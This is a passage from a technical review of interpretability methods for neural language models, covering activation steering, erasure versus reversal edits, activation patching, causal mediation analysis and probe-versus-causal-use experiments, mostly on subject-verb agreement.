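It is easier to tell whether an intervention changed a property or just damaged the model when the property has many values. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied how strongly verbs prefer *gave her a book* to *gave a book to her*. They took vectors from Llama-2-13B as it processed sentences with one of the two structures, then added them to the model's state in new sentences. This shifted the model towards the same structure, and the size of the shift depended on the preference of the verb in the original sentence. Reversing the preference of all 22 verbs reversed this relationship, and giving every verb the same preference flattened it. General damage might well flatten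 the relationship, but it is unlikely to reverse it across 22 verbs.

### How reliable are the edits?

Canby and colleagues scored edits to BERT for completeness and selectivity, and defined reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. They compared erasing with reversing, using the same classifiers for both. In the last layer, reversing the subject's grammatical number had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.46 for erasing it.

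Erasing disturbed the other noun's number slightly less than reversing did, but its completeness was only 0.33. Ideally, a separate classifier would give singular and plural equal probability after erasing. A score of 0.33 would result, for example, if it still gave one of them a probability of 83%. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the idea of erasing itself. A reversed state resembles one that a real sentence could produce, since *boy* has a plural, *boys*. But no English noun lacks number altogether, so the classifier was never trained on such a state.

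This favours the decision by Ozaki and colleagues, and by Hao and Linzen, to reverse a property instead of erasing it. But the scores may not carry over to other networks. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures to agreement in two newer transformers, again using the Wikipedia sentences from 2016. The table gives completeness, then selectivity.

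| Edit | Llama-3-8B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal along classifier directions (AlterRep) | 0.95 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.32 |
| Gradient edit, one step | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.44 / 1.00 |
| Gradient edit, repeated steps | 0.54 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.53 |
| Gradient of the verb scores (HDMI) | 0.94 / 0.81 | 0.93 / 0.85 |

Reversal changed the subject's number almost completely in both models, but in Pythia-70M it also badly disturbed the other noun's number, and its reliability was only 0.49. The one-step gradient edit had perfect selectivity in that model, but this does not show that the edit worked well, because its completeness was only 0.44 and an edit that changed nothing would also be perfectly selective.

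The last row shows Khorasani and colleagues' own method, HDMI, which doesn't need a classifier. It moves the state in the direction that most increases the score of the wrong verb relative to the right one. In the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two verbs' output weights. The method is a good way to control a model, but it can't test whether the model uses the subject's number, because the edit would change the verb even if the model had never identified a subject.

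Its high completeness comes from a separately trained number classifier, so it isn't high by construction. But just before the verb, the subject's number nearly always matches the next verb's, so a classifier trained at that point may detect the upcoming verb's number instead of the subject's.

### One axis in models of up to 32 billion parameters

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for the smallest set of directions that controls agreement in each of six language models, and found that one direction was enough in each. To find it, he searched for directions along which the state varied a lot between sentences and which strongly affected the scores of *is*, *was*, *are* and *were*. He then removed everything except this direction, removed only this direction, or reflected the state along it. He reflected the state around its average, which avoids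 the problem with zero described earlier.

The test items were sentence openings like *the key to the cabinets*, in which the attractor always had the opposite number from the subject. The scores are AUCs for the model's preference for plural verbs. A score of 1 means the preference is always stronger after plural subjects than after singular ones, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it is always stronger after singular subjects.

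| Model | Parameters | Unedited | Only the axis | Axis removed | Axis reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

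Keeping only the axis improved every model's agreement accuracy, and removing it lowered every model's accuracy to well below chance. Both results make sense if the rest of the state favours the attractor's number. That would resemble the English LSTM, which has two long-range units and ten short-range ones.

Because the verb scores helped to define the axis, part of its effect on verbs is built in, as with HDMI. Two other results suggest that the axis does more than change the scores of four verbs. A direction calculated without those scores, using only the average states after singular and plural subjects, nearly matched it (cosine similarity 0.92). Reflection also affected *has* and *have*, which were not used to find the axis. For example, Llama 3.1 produced *artificial intelligence have*.

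The axes all come from the last eighth of the models' layers, and those for GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2 come from the final layer. They are good evidence about how a model uses grammatical number to choose a verb, but much weaker evidence about how it works out which noun is the subject.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

All of these edits assume that a property has a direction of its own. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found recurrent networks for which this assumption is false. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Even the smallest, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences without error.

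The smallest GRUs store each symbol along the same direction wherever it occurs in the sequence, and mark its position by the size of the signal. Later symbols get smaller values. A single coordinate with two symbols, A = +1 and B = −1, is enough to show the idea. Let the first symbol count fully and the second one-tenth:

```
A A:   1 + 0.1 =  1.1
A B:   1 - 0.1 =  0.9
B A:  -1 + 0.1 = -0.9
B B:  -1 - 0.1 = -1.1
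```

The network can read the first symbol from the sign of the state, then subtract that symbol's value and read the second symbol from the sign of the remainder. But no single threshold separates the sequences that end in A (1.1 and −0.9) from those that end in B (0.9 and −1.1). Reflecting the state turns 0.9 into −0.9, which changes both symbols, from A B to B A. Erasing the state removes both symbols. To change only the second symbol of A B, a researcher has to add 0.2 to the state, which gives 1.1.

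Csordás and colleagues tested two edits on the real GRUs. The linear edit used a separate set of learned directions for each position and replaced the hidden state's values along those directions with values from another sequence. The other edit added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors to the hidden state, scaled according to position. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each edit produced exactly the intended sequence.

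| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Scaled edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The linear edit failed completely in the small networks, even though they used the stored information to repeat the sequence. Classifiers that tried to read the whole sequence at once also failed, including one with a hidden layer. Only classifiers that read and removed one symbol at a time succeeded. A failed edit or classifier can therefore mean that the researcher assumed the wrong kind of encoding.

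Both edits worked in the largest networks. The gates in these networks shut sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own directions, but the scaled edit could approximate this pattern well enough to succeed. So a successful edit isn't enough to identify the code either.

A shortage of dimensions probably explains the difference. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for each to have its own independent direction in a state with 48 or 64 units. A language model that has to remember whether one subject is singular or plural doesn't have this problem, and the results from BERT and the larger transformers suggest that a linear edit is usually adequate for grammatical number. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can also learn codes based on magnitude, but they didn't test LSTMs.

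Agreement is most likely to involve such a code in nested clauses, because the network has to keep several grammatical numbers in order. For example, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues found the numbers of three nouns in one LSTM unit. Reflecting that unit would reverse all three together, and an experimenter who meant to change only one could easily misread the result.

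## Replacing a hidden state with one from another sentence

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with values the network computed on another sentence, whereas gradient edits and subspace edits calculate the new values from a classifier or a set of directions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. Other names include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but notes that some researchers also use "activation patching" for ablations and other edits.

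### One pair worked by hand

To apply the method to *The key to the cabinets* and *The keys to the cabinet*, a researcher would:

1. Run the network on *The keys to the cabinet* and save its state after every word.
2. Run it on *The key to the cabinets* and record the log-probabilities of *is* and *are*.
3. Run it on *The key to the cabinets* again, pause at a chosen word, replace part of the state with the values saved at the same word of the other sentence, and let the network continue.
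4. Measure how much the difference D = log p(*is*) − log p(*are*) has changed.

In this example with invented values, one long-range unit stores the subject's grammatical number, and a group of short-range units tracks the number of the latest noun. After *The key to the cabinets*, the long-range unit adds 2.8 to D and the short-range units subtract 1.6. That leaves D = 1.2, so *is* is 3.3 times as likely as *are*. After *The keys to the cabinet*, both signs reverse and D is −1.2. The table shows what happens if a researcher copies each part of the hidden state from one sentence into the other just before the verb.

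| Copied into *The key to the cabinets* | Long-range unit | Short-range units | D | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 | −1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Long-range unit | −2.8 | −1.6 | −4.4 | −5.6 |
| Short-range units | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | +3.2 |
| Both | −2.8 | 1.6 | −1.2 | −2.4 |

The direction of the shift shows which noun's number the copied values encode, because the subject and the attractor change number in opposite directions. But copying both kinds of unit together has less than half the effect of copying the long-range unit alone, because the two changes partly cancel. Using *The keys to the cabinets* as the source instead isolates the subject's number, since the short-range units then have the same values in both runs and copying them changes nothing.

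### Copying the whole state of an LSTM

In an LSTM, earlier words can affect later ones only through h and c. Suppose a researcher copies both vectors, in both layers, from *The keys to the cabinet* into a sentence whose subject is followed by *to the cabinets*. If the researcher copies them right after the subject, the network processes *to the cabinets* starting from the state that *The keys* produced, so its output is the same as for *The keys to the cabinets*. Copying them just before the verb gives the same output as *The keys to the cabinet*. Both results are certain in advance, and the researcher could also get them by entering those words directly.

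To find where the state holds a piece of information, a researcher would have to copy only part of it, such as c but not h, one layer but not the other, or one unit at a time. For the English LSTM, copying single units would be a natural follow-up to the ablations of units 776 and 988. Each unit would get the value it takes when the subject has the other number, instead of zero. Repeating the copy at each word would also show when the network uses that value, which the ablations could not.

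In a transformer, replacing the state at one word leaves the states at earlier words unchanged, and the model can still use them when it processes later words. So even replacing a full layer's state at that word can help locate information.

### Realistic values, unwanted differences

The gradient edit that Giulianelli and colleagues used on the LSTM can strengthen a faint signal until it determines which verb form the network predicts. Copying a hidden state from another sentence avoids this problem because the copied values are no stronger than those the network produced itself. Copying also doesn't need a classifier.

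The disadvantage is that the copied values carry everything that differs between the two inputs, not just grammatical number. If the source sentence has a different subject noun, for example, the copy may also transfer that noun's meaning. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) similarly warns that replacing whole states in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, may transfer content, context and how far the computation has progressed together.

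A narrower copy reduces this problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching one neuron is a special case of patching a subspace, with the neuron's own axis as the direction. For any direction b of length 1, the copy is:

```
x' = x + ((x_source - x) . b) * b
```

The network actually produced the new component, so copying it avoids the problem with reflecting around zero. But the researcher still has to find the right direction, and the result mixes parts of two states in a way that may not arise from any single sentence.

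A change in the output also doesn't show that the copied content caused it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences like *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, where the model should continue with *Mary*. In a fully trained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the correct name's score was 3.79 higher than the repeated name's. Replacing the state at the second *John* with one from a sentence that had another name there lowered this difference by 4.123. Replacing it with random vectors of the same length as the original states lowered the difference by 4.126. The drop came from losing the original state, and the name in the other sentence had almost no effect.

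### Direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used copying to measure how much of an input's effect passes through one part of a network. The idea comes from causal inference in statistics. For example, a drug may act on an illness directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the illness. In a network, a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

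They measured three effects:

- The total effect is the change in the output when the input changes.
- The direct effect is the change when the input changes but the chosen part keeps its old values.
- The indirect effect is the change when the input stays the same but the chosen part takes the values it would have had with the new input. This is activation patching.

In the worked agreement example, the total effect on D is −2.4. The indirect effect through the long-range unit is −5.6 and the direct effect is +3.2. These sum to the total because the example adds the units' contributions. Real networks are nonlinear, so the two effects need not sum to the total, but Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they approximately did in their models.

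They studied gender bias in one version of GPT-2. After *The nurse said that*, the model gave *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing *nurse* with *man* changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which is 92.6 here. In another experiment, on how the smallest standard GPT-2 interprets pronouns, copying 10 of its 144 attention heads had as much effect as copying all of them.

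### Mediation applied to agreement

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same analysis to five sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers. They extended the sentence templates from Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM study and tested 300 sentence openings for each of six structures. They always changed the input by replacing a singular subject with its plural or the reverse.

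They divide the probability of the wrong verb form by that of the right one, and call the result y. The total effect then depends on both versions of the sentence:

```
total effect = 1 / (y_singular * y_plural) - 1
```

If the right form is 50 times as likely as the wrong one after the singular subject and 40 times as likely after the plural subject, the total effect is 50 × 40 − 1 = 1,999. When the verb came right after its subject, the average effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000. Adverbs between the subject and verb increased the effect, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming, while prepositional phrases and relative clauses reduced it.

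Larger models did not consistently show larger effects, although earlier studies had found that they were more accurate. This may be partly because the effects were averaged across sentences, which lets a few very confident predictions dominate the result. For example, nine sentences with an effect of 100 and one with an effect of 10,000 have an average of 1,090.

To find the neurons involved, Finlayson and colleagues set each neuron to the value it would have had with the other form of the subject, singular or plural. They averaged the indirect effects of the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effect kept growing towards the top layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effect peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 has separate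 mechanisms for the two cases, and they compare these to the short-range and long-range units in the LSTM.

The transformer's architecture offers another explanation. Vig and colleagues had copied neuron activations at the position of the profession word, such as *nurse*. If Finlayson and colleagues likewise copied them at the subject, changing the top layer could affect the verb only when the subject came immediately before it. In all other sentences, information from the subject can reach the verb only through attention heads in a higher layer, and the top layer has none above it. Its effect in those sentences would be zero, however the model handles agreement.

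This might also explain the results for XLNet, a transformer that showed the same pattern in all structures, with an effect near zero in the final layer. XLNet computes its prediction at the position of the missing word, and the subject is never at that position. Finlayson and colleagues instead suggest that XLNet developed a single mechanism because it trains on many word orders.

The study also found that in layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2, grammatically similar structures shared more of the important neurons than less similar ones did. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) cites the study as causal work on shared mechanisms and extends the question to components such as attention heads.

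### Predicting the answer after a swap

A swap is more informative when the researcher predicts exactly what the network should output afterwards. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace the values at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

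Other hypotheses predict different outputs. If the location stored only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it stored the final sum, the output would be 15, and if the network didn't use the location, the output would still be 6. General damage could produce almost any number but would be unlikely to produce the predicted number across many pairs. The same test is weaker for agreement, which has only two possible answers.

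Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, had already used such swaps to study how BERT handles negation. Holding flowers implies holding plants, but *not* reverses the implication, so children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers. A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the relation between the two nouns and reversing it if the sentence contains *not*. BERT at first got only 2.2% of the examples with negation right, but additional training on such examples raised this to 90.0%. After this training, the swaps gave the results the algorithm predicts on large subsets of the examples, but not all.

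The 2021 study compared BERT with an LSTM on harder inferences involving words like *every*, *some* and *no*. BERT was 88.50% accurate on new examples. Swaps showed that it partly followed the proposed algorithm, but revealed no such structure in the LSTM. This is only weak evidence about what LSTMs can represent, because this one had not learned the task. It was 99.42% accurate on its training examples but only 46.32% on new ones, so it had probably memorised much of the training set.

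### Replacing one word in a recurrent network's state

Copying part of a state can transfer only what the chosen units or directions contain. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) replaced the information about a single word in a state, even though that information was spread over every unit. Their network turned commands into actions, such as *jump opposite left* into two left turns and a jump. A GRU with 100 units read the command, and a second network produced the actions from the GRU's final state. The full network was correct on 98.47% of test commands.

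They approximated the GRU's final state with a formula that adds up one term for each word. Each term combines a vector for the word with a vector for its role, such as its position in the command. A separate network learned the roles. When they replaced the GRU's whole state with the formula's result, the network that produces the actions still got them right 94.83% of the time. With the best set of roles they defined by hand, it got them right only 44.00% of the time.

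The formula makes it possible to change one word and leave the others alone:

```
new state = old state - (opposite, in its role) + (around, in its role)
```

The network should then respond as if the command had been *jump around left*. Soulos and colleagues call this constituent surgery, and it usually worked even after several replacements in a row. It differs from activation patching because the new values come from a fitted formula instead of another run, which makes it closer to a gradient edit, which needs a fitted classifier. But the formula has to account for the whole state well enough for the second network to use it, while a classifier only has to detect one property.

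A successor study, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to other networks. Ten GRUs learned to reverse lists of letters. States computed with a formula that counts each letter's position from both ends could replace the networks' own states with at least 99.98% accuracy. Replacing single letters also worked almost perfectly.

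McCoy and colleagues then edited the internal states of GPT-OSS-20b, a transformer with about 20 billion parameters. Across 31 types of edit, in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. In one language task, the model had to rewrite past-tense sentences in the present tense, and the researchers edited its states to move a relative clause from the object to the subject. A verb in the clause then had to change from singular to plural to agree with the new noun. Edits that moved relative clauses succeeded 95.8% of the time.

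These edits changed the states at many words and layers. Changing only the states of the edited words worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less well for moving one. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at that word and spreads information about the word's place in the structure more widely.

### Patching in Mamba

Mamba models are newer language models that also carry a state from word to word. The current input controls how the state changes, much as it helps control an LSTM's gates, but Mamba's design allows faster parallel training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) adapted an activation patching method developed for transformers to find where Mamba recalls facts. Another transformer method, which blocks attention between chosen words, was harder to adapt because Mamba has no attention.

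Each block in Mamba's stack passes one vector per word up to the next block, as a transformer layer does, and also keeps a recurrent state. Replacing the vector a block passes up at one word doesn't change that block's own recurrent state, so the patch is only partial, unlike copying all of h and c in an LSTM.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which dimensions to patch in Mamba. Dimensions chosen with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe a state with a few active features, had a causal effect of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for those chosen with classifiers. The scores for whether a group of dimensions was sufficient by itself were 0.58 for sparse autoencoders and 0.42 for classifiers. The paper concludes that no group is sufficient alone and that Mamba's behaviour depends on several in combination.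 Neither Mamba study tested agreement, so they don't show whether Mamba has anything like the LSTM's number units.

### Patching the attractor during training

Dahiya and Blondin also tested agreement, using sentences with an attractor. At several points in training, they replaced the state at the attractor with the state from a matched control sentence. This barely changed the model's preference, with an effect of +0.020 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.023) at training step 256 and +0.022 (0.017 to 0.028) at the end of training. The effect was positive at every point tested.

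The researchers were looking for an effect that reversed during training. They found one in the naming task, where disrupting the state at the repeated name helped the model early in training and hurt it later. They found no such reversal in the agreement task, which they present as a negative case. Effect sizes can't be compared across tasks because each task has its own score.

The small early effect is surprising because Michaelov and Arnett's models tended to follow the nearest noun around step 256, so replacing the attractor's state might have been expected to help a lot. The model's preferences may still have been weak at that point. Or the patch may have been applied at too high a layer, after attention heads in lower layers had already passed on the attractor's number, in which case the attractor could still have had a large influence through other positions.

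The effect at the attractor can stay constant even when part of the mechanism changes, as Yao and colleagues found with the attention heads in Pythia-1b.

### What later work took from the LSTM studies

Later authors recognised the 2018 gradient edit as an early intervention on a language model's internal state, but their citations don't show that they got the idea of copying a hidden state from one sentence to another from it.

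Vig and colleagues list Giulianelli and colleagues first among earlier causal approaches to language networks. They describe the gradient edit and say that their own work differs in measuring direct and indirect effects, for which they credit the literature on causal inference. Geiger and colleagues discuss two earlier intervention studies in their 2020 study of negation, one by Giulianelli and colleagues and one by Vig and colleagues. Their 2021 study lists Giulianelli and colleagues' LSTM work among "task-specific analyses" rather than general methods. *Causal Abstraction* leaves it out of a long list of works that use interchange interventions, which makes sense because Giulianelli and colleagues did not exchange states between inputs.

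The LSTM work has a more concrete link to Finlayson and colleagues, who used sentence templates from Lakretz and colleagues, cited both LSTM studies as causal analyses of agreement, and compared their own results with the LSTM's short-range and long-range units. They took the problem and much of the test material from the LSTM work, but their method came from Vig and colleagues.

Constituent surgery resembles the intervention in the 2018 study, but Soulos and colleagues cite that study only as an example of probing. They compare their own edits to earlier arithmetic with word vectors, in which subtracting one word's vector and adding another's gives a new meaning. McCoy and colleagues list the 2018 study among causal interventions, but only in 2026, long after constituent surgery was developed. Dahiya and Blondin credit their methods to Vig and colleagues and to the 2021 study by Geiger and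 colleagues, and don't cite the LSTM studies.

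## Experiments that compare what can be read with what is used

Decoding and editing can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, and the type of disagreement often suggests its cause. A classifier may read information that the network doesn't use, such as a remnant of earlier processing, a correlated feature or a spare copy. It may also miss information that the network uses, because the network stores it in a form the classifier can't express.

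### Number that is useless but readable

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a classifier could still read subject number from a network when that information was useless for the network's task. The task was natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A bidirectional LSTM turned each sentence into a vector, and an output network compared the two vectors. For the main experiment, they kept only the 102,452 training pairs in which both sentences had a singular subject. Subject number was the same in every example, so it could not help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same network on a set of the same size in which subject number varied.

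They then trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict subject number from the sentence vectors. Half of the sentences had singular subjects and half had plural subjects. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent when the sentence vector was the LSTM's last state.

| Word vectors | Trained on mixed subjects | Trained on singular subjects only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 81.5 | 78.9 |
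| Learned from scratch | 69.1 | 68.8 |

The classifier recovered grammatical number almost as accurately when it was useless as when it might have helped. The classifier can't have memorised the subject nouns, because the test nouns did not occur in its training sentences. Much of the information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy dropped by 10 to 12 points without them. The inference task doesn't penalise the LSTM for passing that information on, so it stays in the hidden state.

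The control was imperfect. The automatic method for selecting singular subjects matched the standard labels only 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably got in. Objects and other nouns still varied in number, and the sentences included their verbs, so the classifier may have read the number from a word like *are*.

An artificial task avoids these problems. Ravichander and colleagues trained an LSTM on pairs of strings made of *a* and *b*, where the correct answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The LSTM got every answer right, so the *c* did not affect its answers. Yet a classifier trained on the LSTM's state detected whether a string contained a *c* with 90.3% accuracy, compared with about 50% by chance.

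They also tried to make the LSTM discard the *c* by training it to make a second classifier fail while it learned the task. That classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, but a new one trained afterwards scored between 94.5% and 100%, so the LSTM still encoded the letter in a form the earlier classifier could not read.

These experiments test whether a network needs a property. They don't edit any states, so subject number could still have influenced some answers in the language task.

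### Brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did edit the network, on a task whose structure they could calculate exactly. Their transformers had two layers with one attention head each and learned sequences like ([{}]), in which the latest bracket to open is always the next to close. The main model used 20 types of bracket, with up to ten open at a time. The researchers looked for three properties:

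- Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example.
- Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by the nested pairs.
- The top of the stack is the latest bracket that is still open, which determines the type of the next closing bracket.

A classifier identified the top of the stack from the state with 100% accuracy. Depth was harder to decode, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values. Distance was at best weakly decodable, with a correlation of 0.35 and larger squared errors than always guessing the average would give.

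Accuracy was measured on closing brackets whose partner was at least ten positions back. Removing the depth directions from the state did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions from the main model had no effect either, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Blocking the second layer's head from attending to the top of the stack lowered accuracy in the harder versions by 97 points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random position.

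Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the model uses only the top of the stack is hard to accept as it stands, because they tested depth and the top of the stack in different ways. Removing the top-of-stack direction from the state, as they had done for depth, also had a far smaller effect than blocking attention. Yet whatever the attention head retrieves has to pass through the state to reach the output. A single direction probably can't hold all the differences between 20 bracket types, so the rest of the state may have kept usable information about the top bracket.

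The model may also use the distance and depth directions earlier, when the head's attention is set by comparing vectors called queries and keys. Removing the components of these vectors that matched the classifiers' directions lowered attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 is all of the head's attention. The researchers removed 8 to 32 of 64 dimensions and report no comparison with removing random ones, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the vectors. If the directions do help the head find the correct bracket, a classifier on the last layer is reading information left over from a step that has already finished.

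The choice of score also matters, because a score based on matching distant brackets would not show whether the model uses depth to predict the next symbol at the depth limits. Only a closing bracket can follow at the maximum depth, and only an opening bracket or the end of the sequence can follow at depth zero.

A small pilot applied the same methods to subject-verb agreement. The sentences came from a template with one subject, up to three prepositional phrases containing randomly singular or plural nouns, and a marker where the verb belongs. All four training runs reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy, and classifiers read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. In three runs, blocking attention from the verb marker to the subject reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The fourth model used both layers to carry this information, so the researchers had to block attention in both.

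This is good evidence that the models retrieve the subject's number through a specific attention link. It doesn't show that number can be readable but unused, because the pilot reports no edit that removes a decoded direction. If the subject always comes first, as in *the key to the cabinets*, a model could also get the template right by retrieving the first noun's number.

### An accurate classifier on an inert direction

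When an edit along a classifier's direction fails, the network may still use the property along another direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how ordinary linear regression can end up on the wrong one. After rotating the state so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, the regression gives each coordinate this weight:

```
weight = covariance with the property / (variance + penalty)
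```

Plain regression has no penalty. Suppose a coordinate that the network uses has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the property, while a faint, unused one has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001:

```
no penalty:      used 1 / 4   = 0.25    unused 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10
penalty of 0.1:  used 1 / 4.1 = 0.24    unused 0.001 / 0.1001 = 0.01
```

Without the penalty, the classifier's direction points almost entirely along the unused coordinate, because dividing by a tiny variance magnifies a weak correlation. An edit in that direction barely changes the values the network uses.

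One experiment used Llama-2-7B, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The researchers copied the hidden state's component along one direction from one name to another and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. When they found the direction by plain regression, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. Adding a suitable penalty to the regression lowered the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained specifically to make the swaps work. They also searched the 100 coordinates with the largest plain-regression weights for any combination that would change the answer, and found none.

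Testing on new examples revealed the bad classifier in Llama but not in a small transformer trained on an artificial language. In the transformer, plain regression predicted the property about ten times more accurately than the penalised version on unseen sequences, yet edits along the direction it found still had no effect. Plain regression had picked up a faint but real correlation, which held on new data even though the model did not use it in its computation.

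The theory covers regression on continuous quantities, but most classifiers for grammatical number use a different fitting method. The lesson probably carries over, since neither kind of classifier is trained to find a direction that affects the output. In a related experiment, *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that ablating features used by both a classifier and the model flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating the same number of features used only by the classifier.

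### Influential states that a classifier reads poorly

Huang and Chang trained an image model to count objects and found that decoding could both miss information the model used and detect information it did not use. The model divides an image into patches and processes them in 12 layers, along with a summary token from which it computes the answer. The images contained one to ten black squares and rectangles.

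In one test, they took an image with two objects and a copy with one of them removed. In the copy, they replaced the remaining object's state with its state from the two-object image. When they did this in the middle layers, the answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the copy still showed only one object. The object's state must have contained something about the rest of the image, although a linear classifier predicted the total poorly from such patches.

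The network may store the total in a form that a linear classifier can't read from a single patch. Also, the classifier has to choose among ten counts, whereas the swap only has to change the answer from 1 to 2, so a vague signal for "more than one object" could be enough for the swap but not for the classifier. Consistent with this, when the source image had three objects, copying the state of the rectangle into an image with only that rectangle raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

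The summary token showed the opposite mismatch. A classifier could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the model's answer only in the last few layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the token in the middle layers, which would replace the swapped count with one based on the actual image. This explanation is also consistent with the object patches having no effect in the late layers, since attention seems to have stopped carrying their information to the summary token by then. Huang and Chang call the explanation preliminary, and tested one trained model on 20 pairs of images.

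### When the classifier is right and the model is wrong

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why a classifier finding the right answer where the model gives the wrong one doesn't show that the model had the answer and lost it on the way to the output. They gave language models a list that paired names with tasks, then some distracting words, then a question about one name. With six pairs, a fully trained Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters got 272 of 400 questions wrong, and a classifier picked the right task in 225 of those cases.

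Let Z be the correct answer, R the model's final state and S the scores it gives to the possible answers. H is the uncertainty about Z that remains once one knows the item after the bar:

```
H(Z | R) <= H(Z | S) <= H(Z | top choice)
```

The model computes the scores from the state and the top choice from the scores, so neither step can add information about Z. Information lost before the output would appear as a gap between the information about Z in the state and in the scores. Comparing a classifier with the model's top choice leaves out the information in the scores.

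Their counterexample is easy to restate for agreement. Suppose a model scores the two verb forms like this:

| Subject | Score of *is* | Score of *are* | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 0 | −2 | *is* |
| Plural | 0 | −1 | *is* |

The model chooses the wrong verb for every plural subject, although a classifier trained on its state could identify the subject's number every time. The subject's number can also be determined perfectly from the score of *are*, so that information has not been lost. Adding 1.5 to every score of *are* would correct all the errors.

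The English LSTM's output layer computes 50,000 word scores as weighted sums of the 650 coordinates of the final hidden state. Unless the output weights are unusually redundant, one could recover the entire state from the scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether information is lost between the final state and the scores of the 25 possible answers by training one classifier on each. They detected no difference between the classifiers on the fully trained model's errors. This is weak evidence that no information was lost, because neither classifier worked well on the differently worded test questions. The state classifier was right 14.0% of the time and the score classifier 18.1%, while picking one of the six listed tasks at random would give 16.7%. Early in training, the score classifier did much better than the state classifier. This can't be because the scores contain more information,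 since they are computed from the state. With only 20 training examples per answer, the comparison mostly measures how easily each classifier learns.

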